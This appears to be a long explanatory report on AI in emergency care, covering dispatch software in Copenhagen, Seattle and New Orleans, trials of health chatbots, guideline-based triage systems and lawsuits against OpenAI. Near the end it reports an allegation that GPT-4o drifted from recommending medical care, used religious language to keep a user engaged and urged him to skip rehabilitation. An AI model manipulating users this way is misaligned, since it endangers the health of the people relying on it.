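If the driver no longer responds, the car should by default stop in the safest place it can reach, unlock its doors and call for help, giving its location. If the driver is in pain but can still talk, the car could connect them to an emergency dispatcher while it is still moving, and the dispatcher could choose whether to send it to a lay-by, a meeting point with an ambulance or a suitable hospital. Dispatchers can't currently redirect a Tesla, although a relative with the right app can.

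## AI that listens to emergency calls

AI already advises emergency dispatchers in some cities. Callers usually don't know this. They cannot choose the software, see its advice or correct it, so they depend entirely on others, mostly the dispatcher, to supervise it.

### From the call to the ambulance

In Seattle, call-takers answer 911 calls in under 15 seconds on average and pass medical ones to the fire department's alarm centre, according to the City of Seattle's *911 Communications Center*. In Copenhagen, the police answer first and bring in a medical dispatcher, usually a nurse. The dispatcher asks what has happened, decides how urgent it is, and sends an ambulance or offers a lower level of help.

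This sorting by urgency is called triage. Rating a case too low (under-triage) leaves a sick person waiting, while rating it too high (over-triage) ties up an ambulance that somebody else may need. If the patient seems to be in cardiac arrest, the dispatcher also coaches the caller through chest compressions and has someone fetch a defibrillator. Dispatchers do all of this by ear, which is difficult. *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2021) reviews 32 studies of what helps or hinders them in recognising an arrest.

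AI can enter the call in several ways.

| Task | What the AI does | Who could catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Warns of a possible cardiac arrest | The dispatcher |
| Routing | Suggests an ambulance or a nurse | The dispatcher, then the nurse |
| Transcription | Writes down what the caller says | The dispatcher, who also hears the call |
| Translation | Puts the caller's words into the dispatcher's language | Often nobody on the call |
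| Conversation | Speaks to the caller | The caller, or staff who check the recording later |

Translation looks like the most harmless of these, but a dispatcher who needs a translation can't check it, and neither can the caller.

### The Danish cardiac arrest detector

The best evidence on detection comes from Copenhagen, where the ambulance service tested software from a Danish company, Corti. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* describes how one part of the system turned speech into text and another classified the text. Every second, the software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest from everything said so far. It could alert the dispatcher once that probability passed a threshold, but it gave no reasons for the alert.

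On recorded calls, the software had detected 84.1% of cardiac arrests, more than the dispatchers had, with somewhat more false alarms. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a later randomised trial on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. Each time the software detected a possible arrest, it was randomly assigned either to show the dispatcher an alert on the main screen or only to log the detection. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it they had to send an ambulance and a doctor's vehicle immediately. The researchers used a national registry to establish which patients had had an arrest. After exclusions, 654 calls remained.

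| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Mean time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Dispatchers recognised the cardiac arrest about 20 seconds after the alert when they could see it and about 22 seconds after when it was hidden from them, so seeing it saved perhaps two seconds.

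Yet the software was better than the dispatchers at finding arrests. The researchers compared the two on all 169,049 calls that the software processed, which included 1,110 arrests. (It missed a quarter of the service's calls altogether, because its servers were too small and kept going down.)

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
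| Share of suspected arrests that were real | 17.8% | 55.8% |

Speech recognition has improved so much since 2019 that these accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the trial's findings about dispatchers may stay relevant for longer.

### Why better detection did not improve recognition

If dispatchers recognise a share *d* of cardiac arrests unaided, the software catches a share *m* of those they miss, and dispatchers act on a share *a* of those alerts, then dispatchers and software together recognise *d* + (1 − *d*) × *m* × *a* of all arrests. The formula doesn't include the software's overall sensitivity, so even a highly sensitive detector adds nothing if it catches only the arrests that dispatchers already recognise, or if dispatchers ignore its alerts.

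In the trial, *m* was 1 because the researchers included only cardiac arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers without alerts recognised 90.5% of them, so alerts could add at most 9.5 percentage points. Dispatchers with alerts recognised 2.6 points more. If that difference is real, they acted on only about 27% of the alerts that could have helped them. But it could be due to chance, since a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. The researchers planned their sample to detect a gain of 10 points, slightly more than was possible, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

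Dispatchers had good reason to ignore the alerts, because an alert that contradicted the dispatcher was right only about once in 29 times. Across both groups, the software raised 4,283 false alerts, and in 1,519 of these cases the dispatcher had not ordered a full cardiac arrest response. It also flagged 54 real arrests that the dispatchers failed to recognise.

Obeying every alert might still have been the better policy. It would have required about 28 extra ambulance dispatches for each additional arrest recognised, and raised total dispatches by 2.7%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many other patients would have waited longer. Blomberg and colleagues recommend more training for dispatchers and fewer false alarms. A gentler alert might also help. The dispatchers had to choose between ignoring the software and sending a full emergency response, but an alert could have prompted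 them to spend ten seconds asking again whether the patient was breathing normally.

### Seattle's prompts to use a nurse line

In Seattle, Corti's software prompts dispatchers to consider sending less help. Following a wrong prompt there could leave a sick person waiting, whereas a Danish dispatcher who followed a wrong alert sent an ambulance unnecessarily.

Seattle's nurse line opened in February 2022, and the Seattle Fire Department (2022) expected to transfer 8,000 to 10,000 calls a year to it. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line from Texas. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. The fire department changed AMR's contract that year so that ambulances ordered by the nurses no longer had to meet the city's time limits, and the city stopped tracking how long they took.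 Beekman's *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* reports that most callers sent to the line still went to hospital by ambulance, so the change affected most of them.

In June 2026, Daniel Beekman of The Seattle Times revealed the department's use of AI in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*. According to Beekman (2026), the department had worked with Corti since 2019, at first using the AI only to check completed calls, and switched on live prompts in December 2023. The software now analyses every 911 medical call and shows the dispatcher a message when it identifies one as suitable for the nurse line.

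The department did not tell callers or the public about the practice, and did not confirm it until two months after the newspaper began asking. A Seattle ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice, but the city never conducted one for this technology.

### The fire department's defence

Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told a council committee in September 2026 that calls were rising fast and the department had a limited number of units to send. This is a reasonable case for a nurse line, because an ambulance taking someone with a minor problem to hospital is unavailable for a cardiac arrest.

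Scoggins also stressed that dispatchers make the final decision, and the department says it doesn't penalise those who ignore a prompt. Bender and Muldowney (2026) ask in *In Seattle, 911 Uses “AI” to Process Your Calls* whether an LLM will decide who needs an ambulance, but in Seattle a person makes that decision. Councilmember Rob Saka approved of this, and KIRO 7's *‘Humans must be in the loop’* (2026) takes its title from his remarks.

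But dispatchers also need to understand the system to supervise it, and they can't do that without feedback. Scoggins acknowledged to the committee that the department does not track the calls after transferring them. A dispatcher who accepts a bad prompt may therefore never learn that it was bad, and would then have no more reason to doubt a similar one later.

Bob Kettle, who chairs the committee, wants the city to track waits for ambulances ordered by the nurses and consider time limits. Scoggins explains that AMR tracks these calls because "they are now out of our system" (Beekman, *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*). Until its current five-year contract ends, AMR would have to agree to any change. Some other cities have kept time limits for such ambulances or automatically upgrade the response when one is late.

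### Harms before the AI, and outcomes nobody measured

Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 in 2022 and waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher sent her to the nurse line. She called back several times and, according to her estate's lawsuit, died without receiving care. The city and AMR denied the allegations, partly because it was unclear when she died and whether the wait caused her death. AMR settled the case in the summer of 2026.

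The live prompts did not contribute to her wait, because the department introduced them more than a year later. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026) wrongly states that the AI contributed to at least one wrongful death lawsuit. Hogan's case is evidence about the nurse line and its contract, but it still matters for judging the AI, because the same relaxed rules apply to everyone a prompt helps send to that line.

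The main published result is that more callers now go to the nurse line. A Corti press release in 2024 credited the technology with a 50% increase, which the department later corrected to 32%. Neither figure measures whether the extra transfers were right. Suppose the number rose by 32%, from 5,000 a year to 6,600. If all 1,600 extra callers had minor problems, the prompts freed ambulances without harming those callers. If 2% of them were seriously ill, 32 people a year were wrongly sent to the nurse line.

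Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Danish trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates. He told a symposium in 2025 that this had not happened. Greater consistency was the department's stated reason for the prompts, and it is the only aim with a reported result. Sayre nonetheless considered the system validated and wanted to extend it to more serious calls.

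In May 2026 the department had no figures to share on whether the AI improved outcomes for callers.

- How long do callers wait for an ambulance ordered by a nurse?
- How many of the callers transferred after a prompt needed urgent care?
- Did other patients get an ambulance sooner as a result?

Officials told the council in September that the University of Washington was evaluating the programme. The Danish trial offers a good model. The department could hide the prompts on a random half of eligible calls, link the calls to hospital and death records, and compare patients' outcomes. The results would come too late for people who called in the roughly two and a half years before the council's hearing, but they could show the city whether the prompts help patients.

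### The 2019 warning about bias

A technology officer in Seattle's government warned the fire department about AI bias. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026) reports that in 2019 she recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, and that they "apparently went almost nowhere". EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo covered accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the department to suspend the AI until it completes a public evaluation.

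The warning also applies to people with no accent or lasting disability. Scoggins told the council that the prompts depend on a caller's words, pace and tone. A stroke can slur speech, and breathlessness can reduce it to single words, so the illness may make the software less accurate. In Northeastern Global News' *911 gets an AI assist* (2026), Stephen Wood, a Northeastern University professor and former flight paramedic, doubts that AI would understand callers who report a diabetic emergency by saying that the patient has "got the sugar".

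None of this proves that Seattle's software is biased. The department could find out fairly cheaply by having people with different accents and speech difficulties read the same descriptions of symptoms, then counting how often the prompt appears for each.

### What to tell callers, and when

Seattle is more open about another Corti product, an app that transcribes conversations between paramedics and patients to help with paperwork. The Seattle Fire Department began testing it in August 2026. Under the department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), crews tell patients about the app before starting it when they can, and leave it off if the patient objects. Callers aren't told about the software used on their calls, even though it may affect whether an ambulance comes quickly.

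Telling every emergency caller that AI is listening would probably be a mistake. The spoken notice would delay help, as long voice prompts on a defibrillator do, and a frightened caller could do little with the information. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, points out that people with a medical emergency have no alternative to 911, so their consent would mean little.

The city could disclose the system on its website and through a public review before anyone needs it. It could also record each prompt so that investigators can later establish whether one influenced a decision. Calo argues that someone wrongly sent outside the 911 system "has a right to know how it happened". The most useful time to inform the caller is at the transfer, when a dispatcher could explain that the nurse line is separate, that an ambulance ordered there may take hours, and that the caller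 should ring 911 again if things get worse. Calling again would help only if it led to a fresh assessment, since Hogan rang back several times and still waited.

### The AI voice in New Orleans

New Orleans lets an AI voice speak directly to some 911 callers, which sounds riskier than Seattle's silent prompts. The city's 911 district had already used the tool for two years, for one narrow kind of call, when the Shreveport Times ran the headline "New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human" in July 2026. The headline was wrong, and the district objected strongly to the article.

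The AI is meant to help when dozens of people call about the same crash. According to the newspaper's corrected version of *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), it answers a new call only if someone has already reported the crash, the district has notified responders, all operators are busy, and the call comes from within 200 metres.

1. The voice tells the caller that they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the crash at that location.
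2. If the caller gives any answer other than "yes", in any language, the call goes back to the queue for a human.
3. If the caller answers "yes", the voice explains that the district knows about the crash. Anyone who was involved or has more information should stay on the line, and others may hang up.
4. The system keeps a recording and log of the call in either case.

This design requires very little from the caller. A man having a heart attack near the crash needs only to say "no", or anything else, to return to the queue he would have been in anyway. The default is to involve a person, so a failure to understand him delays him by only seconds. Seattle's dispatchers can also ignore the software, but a wrong transfer there takes the caller out of the system.

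The remaining danger is that a caller will wrongly answer "yes". A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers over 12 hectares, so it could contain a second crash, and a dazed driver might assume the question is about hers. Wood recalls human dispatchers nearly making a similar mistake when they took a call about a critical injury for a duplicate, until someone asked why anyone would ring 20 minutes later, with helicopters already overhead. The third step gives the driver another chance if she takes in the instruction to stay on the line. Asking "Are you hurt, or is anyone with you hurt?" before mentioning that she may hang up would make her safer, though it would take everyone else a few more seconds.

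### AI on non-emergency lines

Seattle and New Orleans are no longer unusual among American 911 centres in using AI. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports on 3 December that 42% of centres are using, piloting or evaluating it. That figure includes centres that are only considering AI, so the share using it on live emergency calls must be lower. The 740 professionals surveyed thought AI should start with transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human staff.

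AI call-takers have spread fastest on non-emergency lines. According to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*, one named AVA handled more than 35,000 calls within months in Lake County, Indiana, which had a critical shortage of staff. GeekWire lists similar systems in Washington state's Snohomish County, Kitsap County and Tri-Cities area. The same employees often answer both emergency and non-emergency calls, so giving the routine ones to software can free them for emergencies. It may also spare the public long waits, which FOX 13 Seattle's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* puts at up to 40 minutes in some places.

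But people don't always know which number they need. Ruth, with her painkillers and her score of four, might well have chosen the non-emergency line. When Snohomish County's AI went live during a severe storm, it handled about 2,500 calls in its first 48 hours and flagged 149 of them, or 6%, as possible emergencies. That is a good reason to have it look for emergencies, but the number flagged doesn't show how many it missed. Staff could estimate this by listening to a random sample of the other 2,350 or so calls. The sample would need to be large, because even if they checked 300 calls and found no emergencies, about 1% of the unflagged calls could still have been emergencies, or about 24 in two days.

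## Health chatbots and people with sudden symptoms

Someone who types their symptoms into a chatbot usually has nobody else checking the answer, whereas a 911 caller at least has a dispatcher.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a professional. The paper also cites a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which questions about personal symptoms became more common in the evening and at night, when most doctors' offices are closed.

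### The Oxford trial

The best evidence on how people fare with a chatbot comes from a University of Oxford study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online and had each act out up to two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

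The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants then chose a level of care and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

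| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group had about 1.8 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the level of care, and all of them tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

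The level of care matters more to a patient than the diagnosis, because a patient can go to hospital without knowing what is wrong. But the models were not very good at choosing the level of care even when they had the whole scenario, so perfect communication would have raised the users' score only to about 56%.

### Information lost in both directions

One conversation about gallstones shows how a user can leave out information a model needs. The participant asked Command R+ for help but never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Any of these details could have pointed towards gallstones, but a participant without medical training had no particular reason to know they mattered.

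In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in response to a question from the model.

Information was also lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as participants listed one in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were correct, so they could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. One participant relied on the impression that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

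This second loss limits how much a more knowledgeable model can help. If participants had continued to pass on about half of what they were told, only about half of them would have named the right condition, even if the chatbot had mentioned it in every conversation.

In a study by Bean and colleagues, two participants using GPT-4o described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be symptoms of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o advised the first to seek emergency care and the second to lie down in a dark room. The study presents this as inconsistency in the model, which it may be, but only the first participant had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a well-known danger sign. If that caused the difference, the model could have avoided a potentially fatal mistake by asking the second participant how quickly the headache started.

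### Old models and healthy actors

The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are long superseded. The participants were healthy people paid £2.25 to act out a script, which could bias the results in either direction. Real patients might do better because they can feel where it hurts and don't have to find this in a page of text. They might do worse because they may be feverish, frightened and unable to remember the beginning of the answer by the time they reach the end.

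No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published by early December. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but were unsure whether the people using them would benefit.

Simulating patients with software is a poor substitute for a trial with real people. When the Oxford team replaced the participants with an LLM, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the right level of care 57% of the time, both well above the real participants' results. The simulation was also bad at predicting which scenarios people would find difficult, and it had no predictive value for how well they named conditions.

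### Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that lets people connect their medical records. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital system and medical school in New York, published the first independent safety test of it a month later. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) reports about 40 million daily users for the product. That seems to be OpenAI's figure for health questions across all of ChatGPT, which is how Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) reports it. In July, ChatGPT Health still had a waiting list.

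The researchers wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties, and three doctors decided how urgent each one was. They presented every case under 16 conditions, which produced 960 replies. Some conditions changed the patient's race or gender, some added a person who played down the symptoms, and others gave the patient an obstacle such as having no insurance.

According to Hua and colleagues, ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of the clear emergencies too low and 64.8% of the cases suitable for home care too high. It handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well. In one asthma case, however, its explanation listed early signs of respiratory failure and its advice was still to wait. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reports that it also recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the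 blood that needs hospital treatment. (The study found separate faults in the product's suicide alerts.)

OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect how people use the product. A spokesperson quoted in Medical Economics said ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for judging a single message. The objection is fair, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to pick one of four lettered options even if it would normally have asked a question first.

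### The retest

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examines the source of the 51.6% figure. Only four of the 60 cases had an unambiguous emergency label, two describing an asthma attack and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis. Each had 16 variants, which gave 64 replies. Of these, 33 understated the urgency, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. The doctor who reviewed the cases for the retest did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department immediately. The 51.6% therefore comes mostly from asthma cases whose emergency label is disputed.

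The team then ran all 60 basic cases through six leading models from early 2026, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer. They could not test ChatGPT Health because it was unavailable in Australia. With the original instructions, the models chose an acceptable level of care in 82% of cases, close to ChatGPT Health's 80% on the same cases. The results for the four emergencies varied much more.

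| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text answer in the patient's wording that was scored as too low in urgency fell into the category of seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers gave more urgent advice than that category suggests, but the scoring recorded only one letter for each. For ketoacidosis without test results, the usual advice was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them.

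This convinces me not to treat 51.6% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. It is less reassuring for a sick person, because she will get a free-text answer. She has to find her meter, take two readings, compare them with the thresholds in the message and then remember what to do. An alert patient could follow this plan safely, but one who is vomiting and confused may not get past the first step. A nurse on the phone would give her one task and wait for the result.

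### Why the two studies cannot be compared directly

UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses the Oxford and Mount Sinai studies together, but the two studies measured different things. The Oxford team tested people working with a chatbot. Each participant chose what to mention, and the researchers scored the participant's final decision. The Mount Sinai researchers gave the chatbot a complete description and scored its answer.

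A doctor writing up Ruth's case for the Mount Sinai test would have included the painkillers, since they explain her low pain score. In the Oxford design, they would have come up only if Ruth had thought to mention them or the chatbot had asked. A chatbot could therefore get a perfect score on the Mount Sinai test and still misjudge her case.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's own story and a tidy written case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made from the referral letter and history, before any examination or tests, matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. A chatbot can also ask patients questions, although it cannot examine them.

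### Asking before advising

Current models often give advice when they should ask for more information. Hua and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on cases that revealed the patient's information in stages. When the right next step was to ask a question, the models did so only 19% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment too early.

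In one example, a user tells ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, that she feels dizzy and asks what to do. The reply first advises her to sit down, sip water and perhaps eat something. It then lists more than a dozen symptoms that would justify calling 911, followed by the common harmless causes. The questions the model needs her to answer come last. None of this is bad medical information, but a dizzy person has to read about 200 words before reaching those questions.

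These percentages are approximate. The researchers used GPT-5.5 to rebuild the cases from existing medical conversations and to classify the models' replies, many of which mixed questions with advice. One human reviewer agreed with 95% of a sample of these classifications and another with 85%. The reply limit of about 225 words may also have cut off some questions.

Asking questions helps only if the system uses the answers. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed six models conversations between a nurse and a patient a little at a time, and had them rate the urgency at each stage. The models did about as well after the first four turns, which contained the main complaint, as at the end. Deleting later turns made almost no difference.

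Three clinicians rated 50 of the same conversations and scored around 0.9 for agreement with the correct answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best model scored 0.295. The clinicians usually waited for more of the conversation before committing to an answer. Most of the conversations were artificial, and the main tests had the models' extended reasoning switched off, although switching it on did not generally help. If Ruth had typed "back pain" first and mentioned her fever four messages later, a model that behaves like those tested might have kept treating her as someone with a sore back.

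### Making the model follow a nurse's guideline

Nurses who assess patients by telephone choose a written guideline for the main complaint and work through its questions, beginning with the signs that would require an ambulance. The first "yes" determines the level of care, so if a caller has crushing chest pain, the nurse never reaches the questions about home treatment.

In *ALLMTS* (October 2026), Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues built a system that makes an LLM follow the same procedure. The system works from the note a nurse writes during a call.

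1. The model extracts the patient's age, sex and reasons for calling from the note.
2. A search narrows 314 guidelines to a shortlist, and the model chooses one from it.
3. The model answers every question in that guideline with yes or no.
4. A fixed rule finds the most urgent question with the answer "yes" and reads off the level of care attached to it. The model has no say in this step.
5. If that question refers to a more suitable guideline, the system switches to it and repeats the process.

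The system chose the correct one of 14 outcomes in 95% of 566 written scenarios. GPT-5.2, the model it uses, was correct 47% of the time when it only read the note and picked an outcome. Most of the difference came from over-triage, which fell from 44% to 2%. On a subset of 50 scenarios, the system scored 98% and a panel of five nurses scored about 94%. Reviewers can also see which question determined a decision, which would have helped people investigating a wrong transfer in Seattle.

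The 95% result is good evidence that an LLM can apply a guideline faithfully, but weaker evidence that patients would be safer. The company that owns the guidelines wrote the scenarios, and it built each one to test a particular guideline question. The correct answer was whatever the guideline recommended. The unaided model had definitions of the 14 outcomes but no access to the guidelines, so it lost some marks because it lacked their rules.

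The bigger problem for patients is that the system relies on notes written by a nurse and treats anything they don't mention as absent. This is reasonable when a nurse has already asked the important questions. But Ruth never mentioned her painkillers, so a system that read her messages this way would conclude she had taken none. A version for patients would have to ask each important question itself and record "not asked" and "not sure" separately from "no".

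### Rules can also make triage worse

In November 2026 a team led from Duke University published SAFE-Triage, a framework for evaluating triage tools that deal directly with patients. It combines human ratings, automatic measurements, LLM ratings and simulations. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) applied it to two versions of an LLM tool, one with additional rules. In the largest part of the test, the tools had to sort 10,030 real emergency department cases into five levels of urgency.

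| | LLM with a prompt | The same with added rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct level | 57.5% | 42.8% |
| Rated too low | 13.1% | 29.8% |
| Rated too high | 29.5% | 27.4% |
| Same level on repeated runs | 85% | 100% |
| Average length of output | 230 words | 125 words |

The rules made the tool shorter, easier to read by a standard formula, and perfectly consistent, but they more than doubled the share of patients it rated too low. Someone who checked only readability and consistency would therefore have picked the more dangerous version. The version with rules put 45% of the patients who belonged in the most urgent group at the third level or lower.

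This finding does not contradict the results for the guideline system. Janiszewski and colleagues measured agreement with the guideline the system followed, while Heerschap and colleagues compared their tools with urgency levels from hospital records. The two sets of rules also differed. But the finding shows that adding rules to an LLM does not guarantee safety, and that designers need to test each set of rules against cases its authors did not write.

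Doctors gave both Duke tools some of their lowest marks for whether the tools asked enough questions. People without medical training rated their trust in the version with rules at 3.7 out of 6, compared with 5.2 for the other version.

### One question at a time, then one instruction

A better version of Ruth's chatbot could ask questions in the same order as the nurses and take into account what the studies show about users.

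1. It asks about danger signs first, one short question per screen, with buttons for "yes", "no" and "not sure". For back pain, it would ask early on about fever.
2. Before it asks for a pain score, it asks whether she has taken anything for the pain. If she has, it gives the score little weight.
3. As soon as an answer settles the matter, it stops asking. It doesn't make her finish the questionnaire.
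4. It gives one instruction at the top of the screen, such as "You need to see a doctor tonight", with a button that calls the right service. The reasons and the list of possible causes come below, for anyone who wants them.
5. If she reports a new symptom later, it goes back to the danger signs instead of continuing from its earlier conclusion.

A sick person can use buttons with less effort than an empty text box, and buttons prevent the omission that spoiled the gallstones conversation. But a fixed list can miss an unusual problem, so the user still needs a way to describe it in her own words.

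The default action when a user stops answering needs as much thought as the questions. If Ruth reports a fever and then stops answering, her insurer could have a nurse phone her, because it has her number. A call wouldn't be justified if she went silent after a harmless question about hay fever.

Such a system would also raise many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people use it in one night and 20 of them need urgent care. If the danger questions identify 19 of the 20 but also flag 10% of the others, the system flags 117 people, 98 of whom don't need urgent care. Sending all 117 to hospital would crowd the emergency departments that the 19 need. Having a nurse phone each of them for ten minutes would take about 20 hours of staff time, which is expensive but would mean that a person checks on every flagged user. These figures are invented, and a company would have to measure its own.

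Current models are capable enough for all of these features. A trial like Oxford's, ideally with participants who are actually waiting to see a doctor, could test whether they would help people choose the right level of care.

### Using a chatbot throughout an illness

Research on triage looks at a single decision, but people often keep using a chatbot until they recover. In *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026), 25 patients in China with conditions ranging from broken legs to cancer kept a diary for four weeks. Of the 587 entries that recorded a consultation, 478 involved only LLMs, 80 both LLMs and clinicians, and 29 only clinicians.

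The patients used chatbots differently at different stages. A woman with an inflamed ear asked two chatbots about it, and both recommended an immediate examination, so she went to hospital. Another, who had thyroid cancer, used one to compare three kinds of surgery before choosing. A third, recovering from surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, asked one every day about food, sleep and exercise.

Chatbots seem safer for some tasks than for deciding whether to go to hospital. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes them as helpful for translating jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. A doctor will often see what the chatbot produced, which provides some oversight, but nobody checks the advice it gives someone recovering at home between appointments.

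The diary study probably overstates how much patients in general rely on chatbots. Of its 25 participants, 21 were women, the average age was 25, and all had used LLMs for health before. The researchers also paid $1.50 for each entry but nothing for days without a consultation, which gave participants a small incentive to consult something. The study is still useful evidence that temporary dependence can last for weeks, which gives users time to learn how a chatbot behaves but also to get used to following it. One patient with a perforated eardrum used eight LLM products in a month, which may have helped her notice when their answers conflicted.

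### The Florida lawsuit

A lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 22 July 2026 concerns this kind of prolonged use. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, is suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over medical advice from GPT-4o, one of the models in the Oxford trial. OpenAI retired the model in February 2026. The following account is based on the allegations in his complaint.

According to Reuters, Winters had recurrent dizzy spells in 2025, and the chatbot advised him to stay at home and limit his movement. When he asked about tenderness in his groin, it said this was probably not dangerous. The next day he was in hospital with a nearly fatal pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lungs caused by blood clots. According to the complaint, his doctors thought lack of movement had probably caused it.

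Winters also alleges that the chatbot at first advised him to see a medical professional but stopped doing so over the months, and that it used religious language to keep him engaged. He claims that even after his hospital stay, it urged him to skip the rehabilitation programme his doctors had recommended. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, a statement from his lawyers, calls the conversations "manipulative and coercive".

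OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. Its spokesperson added that treating chatbots as the only influence on people's medical decisions oversimplifies a bigger problem. The company will presumably also dispute the cause of the embolism. A court would have to consider what Winters told the chatbot, what his doctors had advised, and whether he would have sought help sooner without it.

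The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* repeats a description of the case as the first known attempt to hold a general-purpose chatbot's maker liable for bad medical advice. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as medical advice, because the parents of a man who died of an accidental overdose had already sued OpenAI in May, alleging that ChatGPT coached him to take a dangerous combination of drugs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* quotes OpenAI's reply that those conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available.

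If Winters's account is accurate, a general disclaimer would have done little to protect him, because he had reportedly seen several and kept asking. A new check for danger signs when he mentioned the tenderness might have helped more. By then he had been discussing dizziness with the chatbot for months, and the experiments by Srirag and colleagues suggest that a model can keep focusing on the first complaint even in a much shorter conversation.

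Winters wants damages and a pause in the rollout of ChatGPT Health until outside auditors have checked its safety. He also wants the court to make OpenAI's chatbot end a conversation when someone needs immediate medical help. That would stop it from giving further bad advice, but it could also leave a frightened person alone. An emergency dispatcher stays on the line until the ambulance arrives. A chatbot could similarly stay in the conversation but discuss only the emergency, keep the instruction to call an ambulance on the screen, and help the user make the call.

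## Chatbots and people in suicidal or emotional crisis

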